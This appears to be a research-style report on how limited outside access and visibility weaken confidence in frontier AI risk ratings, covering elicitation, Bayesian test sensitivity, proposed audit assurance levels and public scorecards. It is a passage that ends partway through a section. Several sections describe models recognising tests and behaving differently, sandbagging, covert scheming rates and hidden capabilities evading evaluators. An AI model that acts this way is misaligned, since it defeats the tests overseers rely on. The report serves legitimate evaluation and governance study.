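# Assurance gaps in frontier AI risk assessment: what limited outside testing and visibility do to confidence in risk ratings

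## Capability, risk and assurance are three different judgements

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the leading versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Before releasing a new model, its developers test it for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. They also look for behaviour that could cause harm without a malicious user. They publish some of the results and a verdict on how dangerous the model is. Governments, customers and journalists rely on that verdict, but most of them cannot check it.

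Such a publication involves three judgements that readers easily confuse. A capability score measures what a system can do on a set of tests. A risk rating is a judgement of the likelihood and severity of harm from the system, given its capabilities, behaviour, safeguards and use. Assurance is the degree to which confidence in the score or rating is justified, given the evidence and who has checked it. An assurance gap is the difference between how firmly a developer states a rating and how firmly the evidence supports it.

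A capability test score is not enough to set a risk rating, because safety standards define risk as a combination of a harm's severity and its likelihood, and the test measures neither. A highly capable model with strong safeguards may pose less danger than a weaker model without them. The review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers have little guidance on how to use test results in a wider model of risk.

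Two hypothetical systems show why capability, risk and assurance need separate judgements. The first scores near the top on a test of finding software flaws. It runs only inside one bank's network, forty vetted engineers use it, and every session is logged. An independent team with access to the developer's internal documents has spent three months trying to bypass the safeguards and has failed. A low risk rating for this system rests on good evidence. The second system gets a middling score on the same test. Its developer ran the test once, over an afternoon, with a standard prompt, and published only the average. Anyone can download and modify the model. The developer also rates its risk as low. That rating may be correct, but neither the developer nor anyone else has much evidence for it.

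Low assurance does not mean high risk. The second system may well be harmless, and better testing could lower its score as easily as raise it, since a model trained on the test questions can answer them from memory. Thin evidence leaves a wide range of risk levels plausible. The opposite mistake is to treat a failure to find problems as proof that none exist. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns against this in its discussion of red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, because red teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

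A risk rating can change independently of the strength of the evidence behind it. Some researchers have therefore proposed a separate scale for assurance, the AI Assurance Levels. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have long stated their confidence separately from their likelihood estimates.

### Who tests and who reports

Developers hold most of the evidence. Outsiders usually see the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model, describing the model's training, testing and known limitations. A risk report is a developer's published argument about how much risk its systems pose. For example, in its *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026, on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic begins with a threat model, an account of how harm could come about, and then defends a series of claims. Two of these are that its tests found no dangerous goals that the model pursues coherently, and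 that the model could not have undermined those tests.

Two outside evaluators come up often in this field. METR is a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own and reviews developers' risk reports. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), originally called the AI Safety Institute, is a government body that has been building its testing team since November 2023. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI's account of its first year, describes the institute's work as independent verification of what companies claim. AISI does not certify systems as safe, because it considers the science too young. It also sorts its tests into tiers, so two results from the same evaluator can deserve quite different weight. The lightest tests are automated, take a few days, and give low confidence that the testers have seen the most the model can do. The heaviest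 take several weeks and involve outside experts and sometimes trials with human participants.

Access is the set of things an outside assessor may use, namely the model, its reasoning text, internal documents, staff, and time. The reasoning text, or chain of thought, is what a model writes as it reasons before answering or acting. Access determines the assessor's visibility, which is how much of a system, its training, its use and its safeguards the assessor can observe. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies in which testers who saw only a model's outputs detected fewer risks than deeper access would have revealed, but they note that deeper access raises real worries for developers about theft and leaks. Independent confirmation is a check of a claim by people who do not answer to the developer and can use their own methods. The public may still learn less than the assessor did, because some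 published assessments have been redacted, meaning that information was removed at the developer's request.

### Where assurance gaps come from

Bengio and colleagues reviewed the evidence in a February 2026 report, advised by a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. They call the central problem an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict what a model does in the world. In one study they cite, researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. Bengio and colleagues also found no established mechanism for validating a developer's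 decision, before release, that a risk is acceptable.

One source of the gap is weak elicitation, where testers do too little to bring out a model's full ability. A tester who asks once, in plain words, learns less than one who refines the prompts, supplies software tools, allows many attempts or trains the model further on similar tasks. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that an experimental scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work, more than doubled the model's performance on one automated test of AI research compared with the standard scaffold. AISI wrote of its early tests that it had a long way to go before it could claim to come close to what a motivated attacker might extract. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) notes that OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound, because later techniques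 may draw out more.

A second difficulty, harder to fix with effort alone, is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change its behaviour. The term need not imply consciousness. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gathers the published evidence for it. Anthropic's researchers found signs of test recognition in a model's internal activity in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a software-engineering benchmark, and in 16% of a test of destructive coding. The figure was under 1% in real conversations from users who had agreed to the study. During tests, models remark on being tested less often than these internal signs appear. About 9% of transcripts from one test of Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour contained such a remark, but the figures come from different tests, so the comparison is only rough.

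The easiest way to check whether a model recognises a test is to search its text for comments about being tested, but a model can recognise a test without remarking on it. The developer of the Beam model uses this check in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) and warns that a model's silence is no evidence that it failed to recognise the test. In a passage reproduced in the commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 voiced fewer suspicions than its predecessor, but that other analysis showed it could often tell tests from real use without saying so. According to a forum post, *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, the outside evaluator Apollo Research could produce no meaningful results on Opus 4.6 because the model's evaluation awareness was too high.

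A model's recognition that it is being tested undermines the test only if it changes the model's behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo Research have evidence that it sometimes does. Covert misbehaviour rose when they suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and misbehaviour fell when they introduced reasoning about being in a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in test-like settings minus its rate in ordinary use. In their hypothetical example, testers see a model scheme against its users in 5% of runs, and the developer claims that the rate in ordinary use is below 10%. If the differential is minus 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25% and the claim is false, even though the rate in testing was well below 10%.

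Running more of the same tests does not help, as the paper shows with a short proof based on two imaginary models. One shows a behaviour in every test-like setting and never in ordinary use, while the other shows it half the time in both. Averaged over an equal mix of settings, both score 50%, so only an evaluator who compares the two kinds of setting can tell the models apart. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) adds that a test remains a fair sample if the task itself makes the model suspicious, because the same task will probably do so in real use. An artificial environment around the task is a greater concern. To separate the two, AISI's researchers used records of their institute's everyday use of a coding assistant.

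Tests also stop distinguishing between strong models once all of them pass. Claude Opus 4.6 solved close to 100% of Cybench, a set of security challenges, when given 30 attempts at each, and Anthropic concluded that its current cyber benchmarks could no longer track progress or give meaningful signals about future models. Weak elicitation can make a model look safe, whereas a test that every strong model passes leaves the developer unable to rule out danger by measurement. The rating then has to rely on expert opinion, which is much harder for outsiders to check than a score. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry body's account of current practice, describes the usual remedy, which is to write harder variants or find new tasks. Both take time, and new models arrive in the meantime.

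Selective reporting can happen without dishonesty, because a system card condenses months of work and someone has to choose what to include. Samadi describes one such choice in OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, an earlier model. When OpenAI tested how well the model could persuade people, it classed the voice version as low risk and found that the text version "marginally" crossed into medium risk. The scorecard's headline rating is "Medium", and a headline rating is repeated more widely than its qualifier. In this case the summary, if anything, overstated the risk. But a developer can also leave out an unfavourable result, and a reader of the published document would have no way to notice. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' public reports of safety tests often lack detail, which makes it hard to compare models or repeat the work.

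The people who make these choices mostly work for a company that wants to sell the model. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) therefore concludes that self-evaluation is "structurally incapable of ensuring safety". However, no single evaluator can ensure safety, whether internal or external, and a developer's own staff usually see far more of the system than outsiders do. Their conflict of interest does not make their findings false, but it means readers cannot tell whether a favourable rating reflects careful assessment or the company's interests. Companies can reduce the conflict by separating the staff who assess a model from the staff who build it, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends. At Anthropic, a separate internal team critiques the capability findings, but the decision about which safeguards the model needs then rests with the chief executive and another company officer. External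 assessors may not be independent either. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits in which the developer chose the "external" assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and in some cases could veto publication of bad results.

Test results also depend on which version of the model was tested. Training produces a series of snapshots, and Anthropic found that different snapshots of Opus 4.6 were strongest in different fields. It counted the highest score from any of them towards its assessment, including scores from versions without safety training. This approach is cautious, but an outsider with a single snapshot cannot copy it. After release, a developer may add web search, let the model handle longer documents or allow customers to train it further, and AISI lists such changes as reasons to test again. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies also have internal systems more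 capable than anything they sell. A system card for the public product may contain little information about those systems.

### What a clean test result is worth

A numerical example shows how much these faults can matter to a decision. Suppose that, before any testing, experts put the probability that a new model has some dangerous capability at 20%, and testers then look for the capability and find nothing. Suppose also that the test never raises a false alarm, so a harmless model always passes. How far the result should lower the 20% estimate then depends on test sensitivity, the probability that a test detects a dangerous capability or behaviour that is present.

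If 200 of 1,000 models like this one have the capability, a test with a sensitivity of 90% catches 180 and misses 20. Those 20 pass along with the 800 models that lack the capability, so 20 of the 820 that pass, or 2.4%, have it. A test with a sensitivity of 50% misses 100, so 100 of the 900 that pass, or 11.1%, have it. Testers would report finding nothing in both cases, but a model that passes the second test is more than four times as likely to have the capability as one that passes the first.

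In symbols, with a prior probability *p* and a sensitivity *s*, the probability that the capability is present after a clean result is

*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)].

This is Bayes' rule. Engineers use a version that also accounts for false alarms when a sensor reports no target, as in *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019).

Usually nobody knows the sensitivity. If 90% and 50% seem equally likely, the test misses 60 of the 200 dangerous models on average, 860 models pass, and the probability is 7.0%. (That is slightly above the midpoint of 2.4% and 11.1%. A weak test lets more models pass, so a pass is itself slight evidence that the test was weak.)

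Suppose the developer may release the model only if the probability is below 5%, an illustrative limit. At 7.0% the model has to wait. A reviewer then examines the test rather than the model, perhaps by trying it on other models known to have the capability and counting how many it detects. If the sensitivity is 90%, the probability drops to 2.4% and the release can go ahead, but if it is 50%, the probability rises to 11.1% and the release stays blocked. The sensitivity has to be above about 79% for the release to go ahead. The reviewer's finding therefore decides whether the model can be released, even though the reviewer has learned nothing new about the model. The developer also has a reason to want the review, because without it the model waits, and with it the chance of a release is a little under one half.

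The other option is to run a second test. Suppose it has a sensitivity of 70% and also finds nothing. If its errors are independent of the first test's, it catches 70% of the 60 dangerous models that the first test missed on average. That leaves 18 dangerous models among the 818 that pass both tests, and the probability falls from 7.0% to 2.2%. If the second test misses the same models as the first, all 60 remain and the probability stays at 7.0%. Real pairs of tests fall somewhere between. To bring the probability under the 5% limit, the second test has to catch at least 30% of the models that the first one missed, or 18 of the 60.

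The value of independent confirmation therefore depends on how differently the second team works, as well as on who employs it. An outside evaluator who uses the developer's prompts, scaffold and snapshot will tend to miss what the developer missed. If the model can recognise both tests, both may fail for that reason, whoever runs the second. A developer's own staff, using a substantially different method, might catch more of these errors than an outsider who repeats the first test. The outsider also has the freedom to report a bad result, a benefit the calculation leaves out because it assumes honest reporting. Bengio and colleagues describe safeguards in similar terms, saying that several layers give strong protection when they are independent, so that one can hold where another fails.

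The simple model's starting point of 20% is an opinion. Someone who started at 5% would be at 2.6% after a clean result from the weak test, and would see no need for a better one. The simple model also ignores false alarms, though they change little here. If the test wrongly flagged one harmless model in ten, the 2.4% would become 2.7%. A bigger problem is that sensitivity is hard to measure. Doctors can measure a medical test's sensitivity on patients they know are ill, but AI evaluators have few models that everyone agrees are dangerous, and a model deliberately trained to have a capability may not resemble one that acquired it by accident.

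Capability is also a matter of degree. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, replace the yes-or-no question with a scale of danger. In their model *y*ₜ is the system's true level, *y*\* is the threshold that matters, and *r*(*u*) is the rate at which tests detect danger at level *u*. The highest level that the tests detect serves as a lower bound on the true level, and the probability that this estimate fails to pass the threshold is

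exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*ₜ.

If the detection rate is constant and the tests miss half of all systems one unit above the threshold, they miss a quarter of those two units above it and nearly all of those that have only just crossed it. A single sensitivity figure doesn't show how detection varies with distance above the threshold. Tests that reliably catch extreme cases can still be late to detect that a system has crossed the threshold, and the delay is longest where evaluators have built few tests for the levels just above it.

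The most awkward problem is that a test's sensitivity can depend on the model being tested. Both the simple calculation and the graded version treat test quality as fixed. But a more capable model may be better at recognising tests, and better at holding back if it has some reason to, so sensitivity may be lowest for the systems that evaluators most need to catch. A model can also help with its own testing. Anthropic disclosed that its staff, short of time, had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for its own evaluations and to analyse the results. The company did not think this a significant risk for that model, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous goals. But that finding came from the same round of evaluations, so a check that does not rely on them would be more useful than running them again.

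## A proposed scale for assurance itself

Most readers of a risk rating cannot tell how thoroughly outsiders have checked it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for showing this, called the AI Assurance Levels. The levels run from 1 to 4 and apply to audits, in which outside experts use a company's confidential information to check its safety and security claims and practices. Miles Brundage, the lead author, spent seven years at OpenAI and co-founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits. Some of his more than 40 co-authors work for evaluators that could conduct the audits, including METR and Apollo Research.

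The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust, from most of what the company says about itself at level 1 to very little at level 4.

### The four levels

A level 1 audit gives "limited assurance". It covers one AI system and takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditors query several versions of the model, read its chain of thought and switch off the classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The company gives them an overview of its safeguards, an organisation chart, interviews with a few key staff and written statements about how it trained the model. The auditors accept those statements largely at face value. Such an audit can find dangerous capabilities that appear under standard tests, basic failures in the safeguards, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. It would miss a capability that appears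 only under skilled elicitation, a model the company never mentioned, and any deliberate concealment.

Even a correct level 1 finding can mislead, because the danger may lie elsewhere in the company. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a finding about one part as if it covered the whole. The public version of a model may be well controlled while staff use an internal version with wider permissions. The company may loosen a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still enable harm once software lets it chain many actions. Protecting the public service well is little help if a thief can copy the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and run the model without safeguards.

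Level 2, "moderate assurance", takes months or longer and covers the company's practices as well as one or more systems. The auditors see part of the model's internal workings, samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company allocated its computing power, and its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. They interview staff in several departments, rerun a sample of the company's own tests and look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. They also verify that the model they are testing is the one customers get. This work can expose carelessness, cherry-picked results and policies that staff ignore. But the auditors assume that the parts they sampled are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving them, so they could miss a hidden training run or a long cover-up.

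Level 3, "high assurance", is an engagement of several years that someone other than the company must fund. The auditors may examine any system, process or decision. They have full access to every model and follow training runs and releases as they happen. They should catch most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs, if the company's records of computing power are good enough. They trust that their monitoring tools work and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Someone who tampered with those tools, or with the hardware before delivery, could still fool them.

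Level 4, "very high assurance", is meant for a company that will cheat whenever it can. Brundage and colleagues took the idea from arms control, and they think a future safety agreement between the United States and China might need it. Several independently chosen teams inspect sites at short notice, destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers who reveal unaccounted-for computing power. They aim to detect even fairly small secret training runs. The auditors assume only that nobody has invented a completely new method of evasion or found a flaw in long-studied cryptography.

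In January 2026, the authors described level 1 as the peak of current practice. They considered METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage risk report that predates the one on Claude Opus 4.6 to be among the first audits to reach it. Three of the authors work at METR. Most evaluators had only the same access as any customer. Even the deepest outside reviews the authors knew of had included only one staff interview.

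The proposal recommends level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A leading company might be, for example, one that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. The proposal gives mid-2026 as the expected date for level 2 methods to be ready. Methods for level 3 could be ready by early 2027 and those for level 4 by late 2027, but only if large investments start soon. The proposal calls for companies to pilot both of these higher levels and leaves open which systems will eventually need them.

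### A high level can carry bad news

An AI Assurance Level grades how well supported an auditor's conclusion is, so an audit can earn a high level even when it finds the system poor. Other schemes grade the system itself. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) offer a "maturity matrix" that scores how well an organisation designed, built and runs an AI system, so a high score reflects well on the system. They tried the matrix on a tool for tagging business documents and another for allocating housing.

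Suppose a company sells a coding assistant called Heron. A level 1 team tests it for four weeks, finds no sign that it can carry out a serious cyberattack, and accepts the company's written statement that no other version is in use. The team reports low risk with limited assurance. A level 3 team then works inside the company and discovers that engineers run a version of Heron without safeguards, that this version can break into well-defended networks, and that nobody reviews its logs. It reports high risk with high assurance, although nothing about Heron changed between the audits.

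If the level 3 team had instead found Heron harmless, it would have reported low risk, as the level 1 team did, but with high assurance.

Published audits may blur this distinction. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to work closely with companies, so companies could fix problems before the results are published. High assurance levels would then appear mostly beside favourable conclusions, and readers could easily start to treat the level as a safety grade.

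### What each kind of access makes checkable

The level an audit can reach depends heavily on access. "Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" (Casper et al., 2024) concludes that evaluators cannot audit a model rigorously if they can only send it questions and read its answers, without looking inside it. Stephen Casper also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* and a paper from the same month that classifies access in more detail, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026).

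Charnock and colleagues treat access as a combination of what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. That time ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which guides developers in complying with the EU AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means, so the paper proposes three access levels. The lowest, with queries and minimal information, might suit a minor update. The highest, with full access to the model's internals and comprehensive information, might suit a model with a sudden leap in abilities. These levels describe what the company provides, whereas the AI Assurance Levels also cover what the auditors do with it and how independent they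 are.

The table combines the two papers' accounts of what an assessor gains from each kind of access and adds what the assessor still cannot determine.

| Access | What an assessor can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Whether dangerous abilities appear under standard tests, and whether simple attacks get past the safeguards | Whether a failed answer reflects inability or a refusal |
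| A version without refusals | How capable the model would be if its safeguards failed, and how much protection the safeguards add | Whether the model is holding back |
| Chain of thought | Whether a poor result reflects a refusal, low effort or a real limit, and whether the reasoning shows dangerous patterns | Anything the model does not write down |
| Weights and fine-tuning (further training by the assessor) | Whether the model has hidden abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out, and whether it is sandbagging | Whether the company has other models |
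| Training records | What went into the model, and whether the declared training accounts for the computing power used | Whether the records are complete |
| Internal documents | Whether the company published a fair selection of its results and followed its own release rules | Whether staff work as the documents describe |
| Interviews | How staff make decisions in practice, and who is responsible for them | Whether staff are candid |

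Deeper access can improve a test. For example, if a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. An evaluator who can read the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs can calculate the chance of that answer directly. Charnock and colleagues similarly argue that sharing these probabilities reduces random variation in test results. They add that deeper access can correct false alarms, because evaluators with more time and context can rerun a worrying test before they report it.

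Researchers often summarize assessors' access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, where grey-box means a partial view of the model's internals and white-box means a full one. These labels are unreliable. Brundage and colleagues class chain of thought and output probabilities as grey-box in one table, but their level 1 audit, which they describe as black-box, includes both. An audit report is clearer if it lists what the assessors could use.

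### What outside assessors are for

Two assessors with the same access may do quite different jobs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes how the Forum's member AI developers use outside assessors, divides the work into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In confirmation, assessors examine the developer's own assessment. They may rerun its tests, review whether the tests measure what they are supposed to, or check whether the results support the conclusion. In robustness work, they test the model with their own methods and try to break its safeguards. In supplementation, they provide the developer with expertise or additional staff, for example in a classified field or during a busy period of testing. Supplementation hardly checks the developer's work, so the outside experts thanked in a system card may have helped with the assessment without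 independently scrutinizing it.

The Forum's "confirmation" is narrower than independent confirmation as this report has used the term, because the assessor stays within the developer's framework. Rerunning a test can reveal a coding error, biased scoring or a result that depends on the exact wording of a prompt, but not an ability the test could never detect. Robustness work is more likely to reveal such an ability, so a second clean result from it is stronger evidence, as in the earlier probability example. However, a reviewer doing confirmation work may find a bad inference in the developer's argument that no further testing would expose. Level 2 audits include both kinds of work.

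The Forum lets developers decide when to bring in outsiders and how much to show them. Brundage and his co-authors want every frontier developer to undergo audits, by auditors who choose their own methods and can widen an inquiry when something looks wrong. Both agree that outside assessment cannot replace internal safety work. Neither side is neutral, since the Forum represents companies that would have to submit to the audits and Brundage runs an organisation that exists to promote such audits.

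### Objections and replies

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. Companies also have to commit staff time, and Charnock and colleagues note that the few employees who know how to set up secure access may be busy. They suggest standard terms to shorten negotiations and a single employee to coordinate each evaluation. Brundage and colleagues argue that the audit level should match the harm a mistaken audit could cause, so most systems would not need the most expensive kind. They expect automation to lower costs but concede auditors may need to spend the savings on more computing power as the stakes rise. They also worry that if only some companies pay for audits, the expense will fall on careful developers while careless ones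 go unexamined.

Security is a harder problem because some of the most useful access is also the most dangerous to share. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its classifiers learns how to get around those classifiers. Output probabilities can reveal parts of a model's design. A malicious evaluator could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan an attack. Even an honest evaluator who works for several companies may carry one company's ideas to another. Charnock and colleagues respond that a company can let evaluators run many internal tests through a controlled interface without handing over the weights. For documents, it can use on-site reading rooms, temporary accounts and logs of who opened what, as other industries do.

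These replies are more convincing for documents than for the deepest technical access. The most ambitious technical solution is a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment in which the evaluator cannot copy the model and the company cannot see the tests. Anthropic and AISI have tried one, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials used only small systems not in commercial use. Companies that refuse all deeper access on security grounds still have a weak case, since they can provide interviews, decision records and chain of thought without handing over the weights.

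There are also too few qualified auditors. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that auditors need a rare mix of technical and governance skills, and that AI companies often hire the people who have it. Brundage told him that "dream teams" could combine staff from audit firms, security testers, AI safety nonprofits and academics. Such teams would spread existing experts more widely without adding new ones, so *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes accreditation and training for academic researchers, including graduate students.

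Many experts own shares in the companies they would audit, so strict independence rules would shrink the pool of potential auditors further. The proposed compromise would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company under audit, but let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. A company could also sue an auditor over an honest but damaging finding, which might lead auditors to avoid the riskiest systems. The proposal therefore includes limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice.

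Nobody has yet carried out an audit at level 3 or 4, so the lists of what these levels would detect are design goals. The main difficulty is proving that the company has left nothing out, because someone could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick or disable a safeguard with a small software change. Brundage and colleagues want developers and funders to pay for research on records that prove how a company used its computing power, and for independent teams to try to defeat the monitoring. Meanwhile, auditors could work inside companies with the same access as employees, as US regulators do at large banks and nuclear plants.

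The authors rank the levels by how much an auditor can rule out, but they give no test sensitivity for any level, including the lower ones, so a reader cannot calculate how far a clean level 2 audit should lower a risk estimate. They suggest a useful experiment in which different auditors receive the same evidence, to see whether they reach the same conclusion.

The last danger is that if audits earn a company cheaper insurance or government contracts, as the authors hope, the company gains from obtaining its assurance level with as little scrutiny as possible. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, warns of auditors "churning out zillions of low-grade audits" for profit, and admits that the paper offers a vision and that usable standards need much more detail. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, a post on an auditing firm's blog, likewise says that the field already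 has a framework and needs the right content for it.

The collapse of the energy company Enron in an accounting scandal is a warning about auditors who depend on their clients. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to avoid relying on any one client and to keep consulting separate. They also want an oversight body that can repeat audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The model is the board that the United States created after Enron to supervise financial auditors. That board's inspections have repeatedly found lax and box-ticking audits, so an AI version might expose bad audits without preventing them.

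Under the proposal, each certification would also lapse when the model, its safeguards or how the company offers it changes significantly, but the field has not agreed on how large a change should trigger a new audit.

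## Scorecards built from public information

Most published ratings of AI developers come from people with none of the access an audit needs. They rely on what companies publish and on tests any customer could run. These ratings are cheap to produce, cover many companies at once and don't require anyone's permission. Their main weakness is missing information, and the organisations that produce them disagree about how to score it.

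### A risk index made from benchmark scores

Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, and loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. In each area, a model gets a capability score for what it can do and a safety score for behavior such as refusing harmful requests. The platform combines the two into a risk index, which rises with capability and falls with safety.

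A simple index of this type, with both scores out of 100, would be

*R* = *C* × (100 − *S*) / 100,

where *C* is the capability score and *S* the safety score. (This version is only an illustration, and Concordia's own formula may weight the scores differently.) A model with a capability score of 80 and a safety score of 90 has a risk index of 8. Suppose the safety tests were too easy, and tests by skilled attackers would have given a safety score of 70. The index should then have been 24, three times as high. An error of the same size in the capability score matters much less. If the true capability score is 100, the index rises only from 8 to 10. An index like this is therefore most fragile for the models that look safest.

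Neither input reflects the strength of the evidence, so a safety score of 90 produces an index of 8 whether the tests behind it were hasty or thorough. Concordia could show how strong the evidence is by publishing a range, such as 8 to 24, and narrowing it as better tests become available.

The first report found that the highest risk index reached by any model had risen over the previous year in all four areas, by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks. Risk indices for the GPT and Claude families stayed low throughout. Those for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models rose early and then fell in every area except loss of control, where the report found no such pattern. The index rose steeply for xAI's Grok in loss of control and for Tencent's Hunyuan in biological risks. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text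 before answering, had much higher capability scores than other models but about the same safety scores.

Some of the underlying figures show how much a safety score depends on the choice of test. On SciKnowEval, a benchmark of harmful biology questions, 40% of models refused more than 80% of the requests, but on SOSBench-Bio, another such benchmark, only 15% did. Concordia treats honesty as an early warning sign for loss of control, which requires a longer inference than judging biological risk from answers to questions about pathogens. Capability scores have similar problems. The best score on the security benchmark CyBench was 40, far below the near-perfect result that Anthropic reported a few months later for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was a newer model and also had repeated attempts at each challenge, and a reader of the index cannot tell how much each of these contributed to the difference.

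Concordia AI published later results in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold". A new version of the platform had launched in July, so anyone comparing the August update with the 2025 figures should check whether older models' scores changed. If they did, some of the rise may come from the method.

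Because the scores come from benchmarks, a developer loses no points for publishing nothing about its own safety testing. Models that a company uses only internally do not appear.

### Grades from an expert panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates companies rather than models, and it counts disclosure. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from system cards, policies, research papers and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, and five replied. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, then graded the companies.

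The evidence covers 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. Reviewers graded only domains in their own field and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. The grades follow the American scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F zero.

| Company | Overall grade (score) | Winter 2025 grade | Risk assessment grade | Answered the 2026 survey |
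|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | No |

The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), covered eight companies, before Mistral was added. Some of the changes since then are smaller than they look. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. It would have kept its old grade if its average in any one domain had been about 0.12 higher, which is less than half the distance between neighbouring grades. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot see how closely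 the panel agreed.

External testing makes up half of the risk assessment domain. Its six indicators include independent review of the developer's evaluations, outside testing before release, and bug bounties, which are payments to people who find and report flaws. The 2026 survey also asked companies to describe their financial, governance and commercial ties to each outside evaluator. These are good questions about assurance, but the answers go into the same grade as the developer's own tests. A C+ could therefore mean thorough internal testing with little outside checking, or mediocre testing with a lot of it. The AI Assurance Levels separate the quality of the testing from how much outsiders have checked it.

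The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes poor transparency hard to tell from poor practice. It also has to assume that official statements are true. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, partly because of the method. Participation is itself an indicator, so a company that doesn't answer loses credit for it and also gives reviewers less evidence on everything else. But answering doesn't guarantee a good grade. Z.ai answered and finished one hundredth of a point above Alibaba Cloud, which did not.

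xAI's F is harder to interpret. The company answered the previous survey but ignored this one, and it dropped from fourth place to seventh. The Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there, which could mean that xAI has no such team or that it has one and hasn't disclosed it. The F doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, which have very different implications for the risk from xAI's models.

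### Percentages for written commitments

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, avoids part of this problem by grading only documents. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, policies that explain how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks. The paper's figures have changed between versions, and those given here come from the third, dated March 2026.

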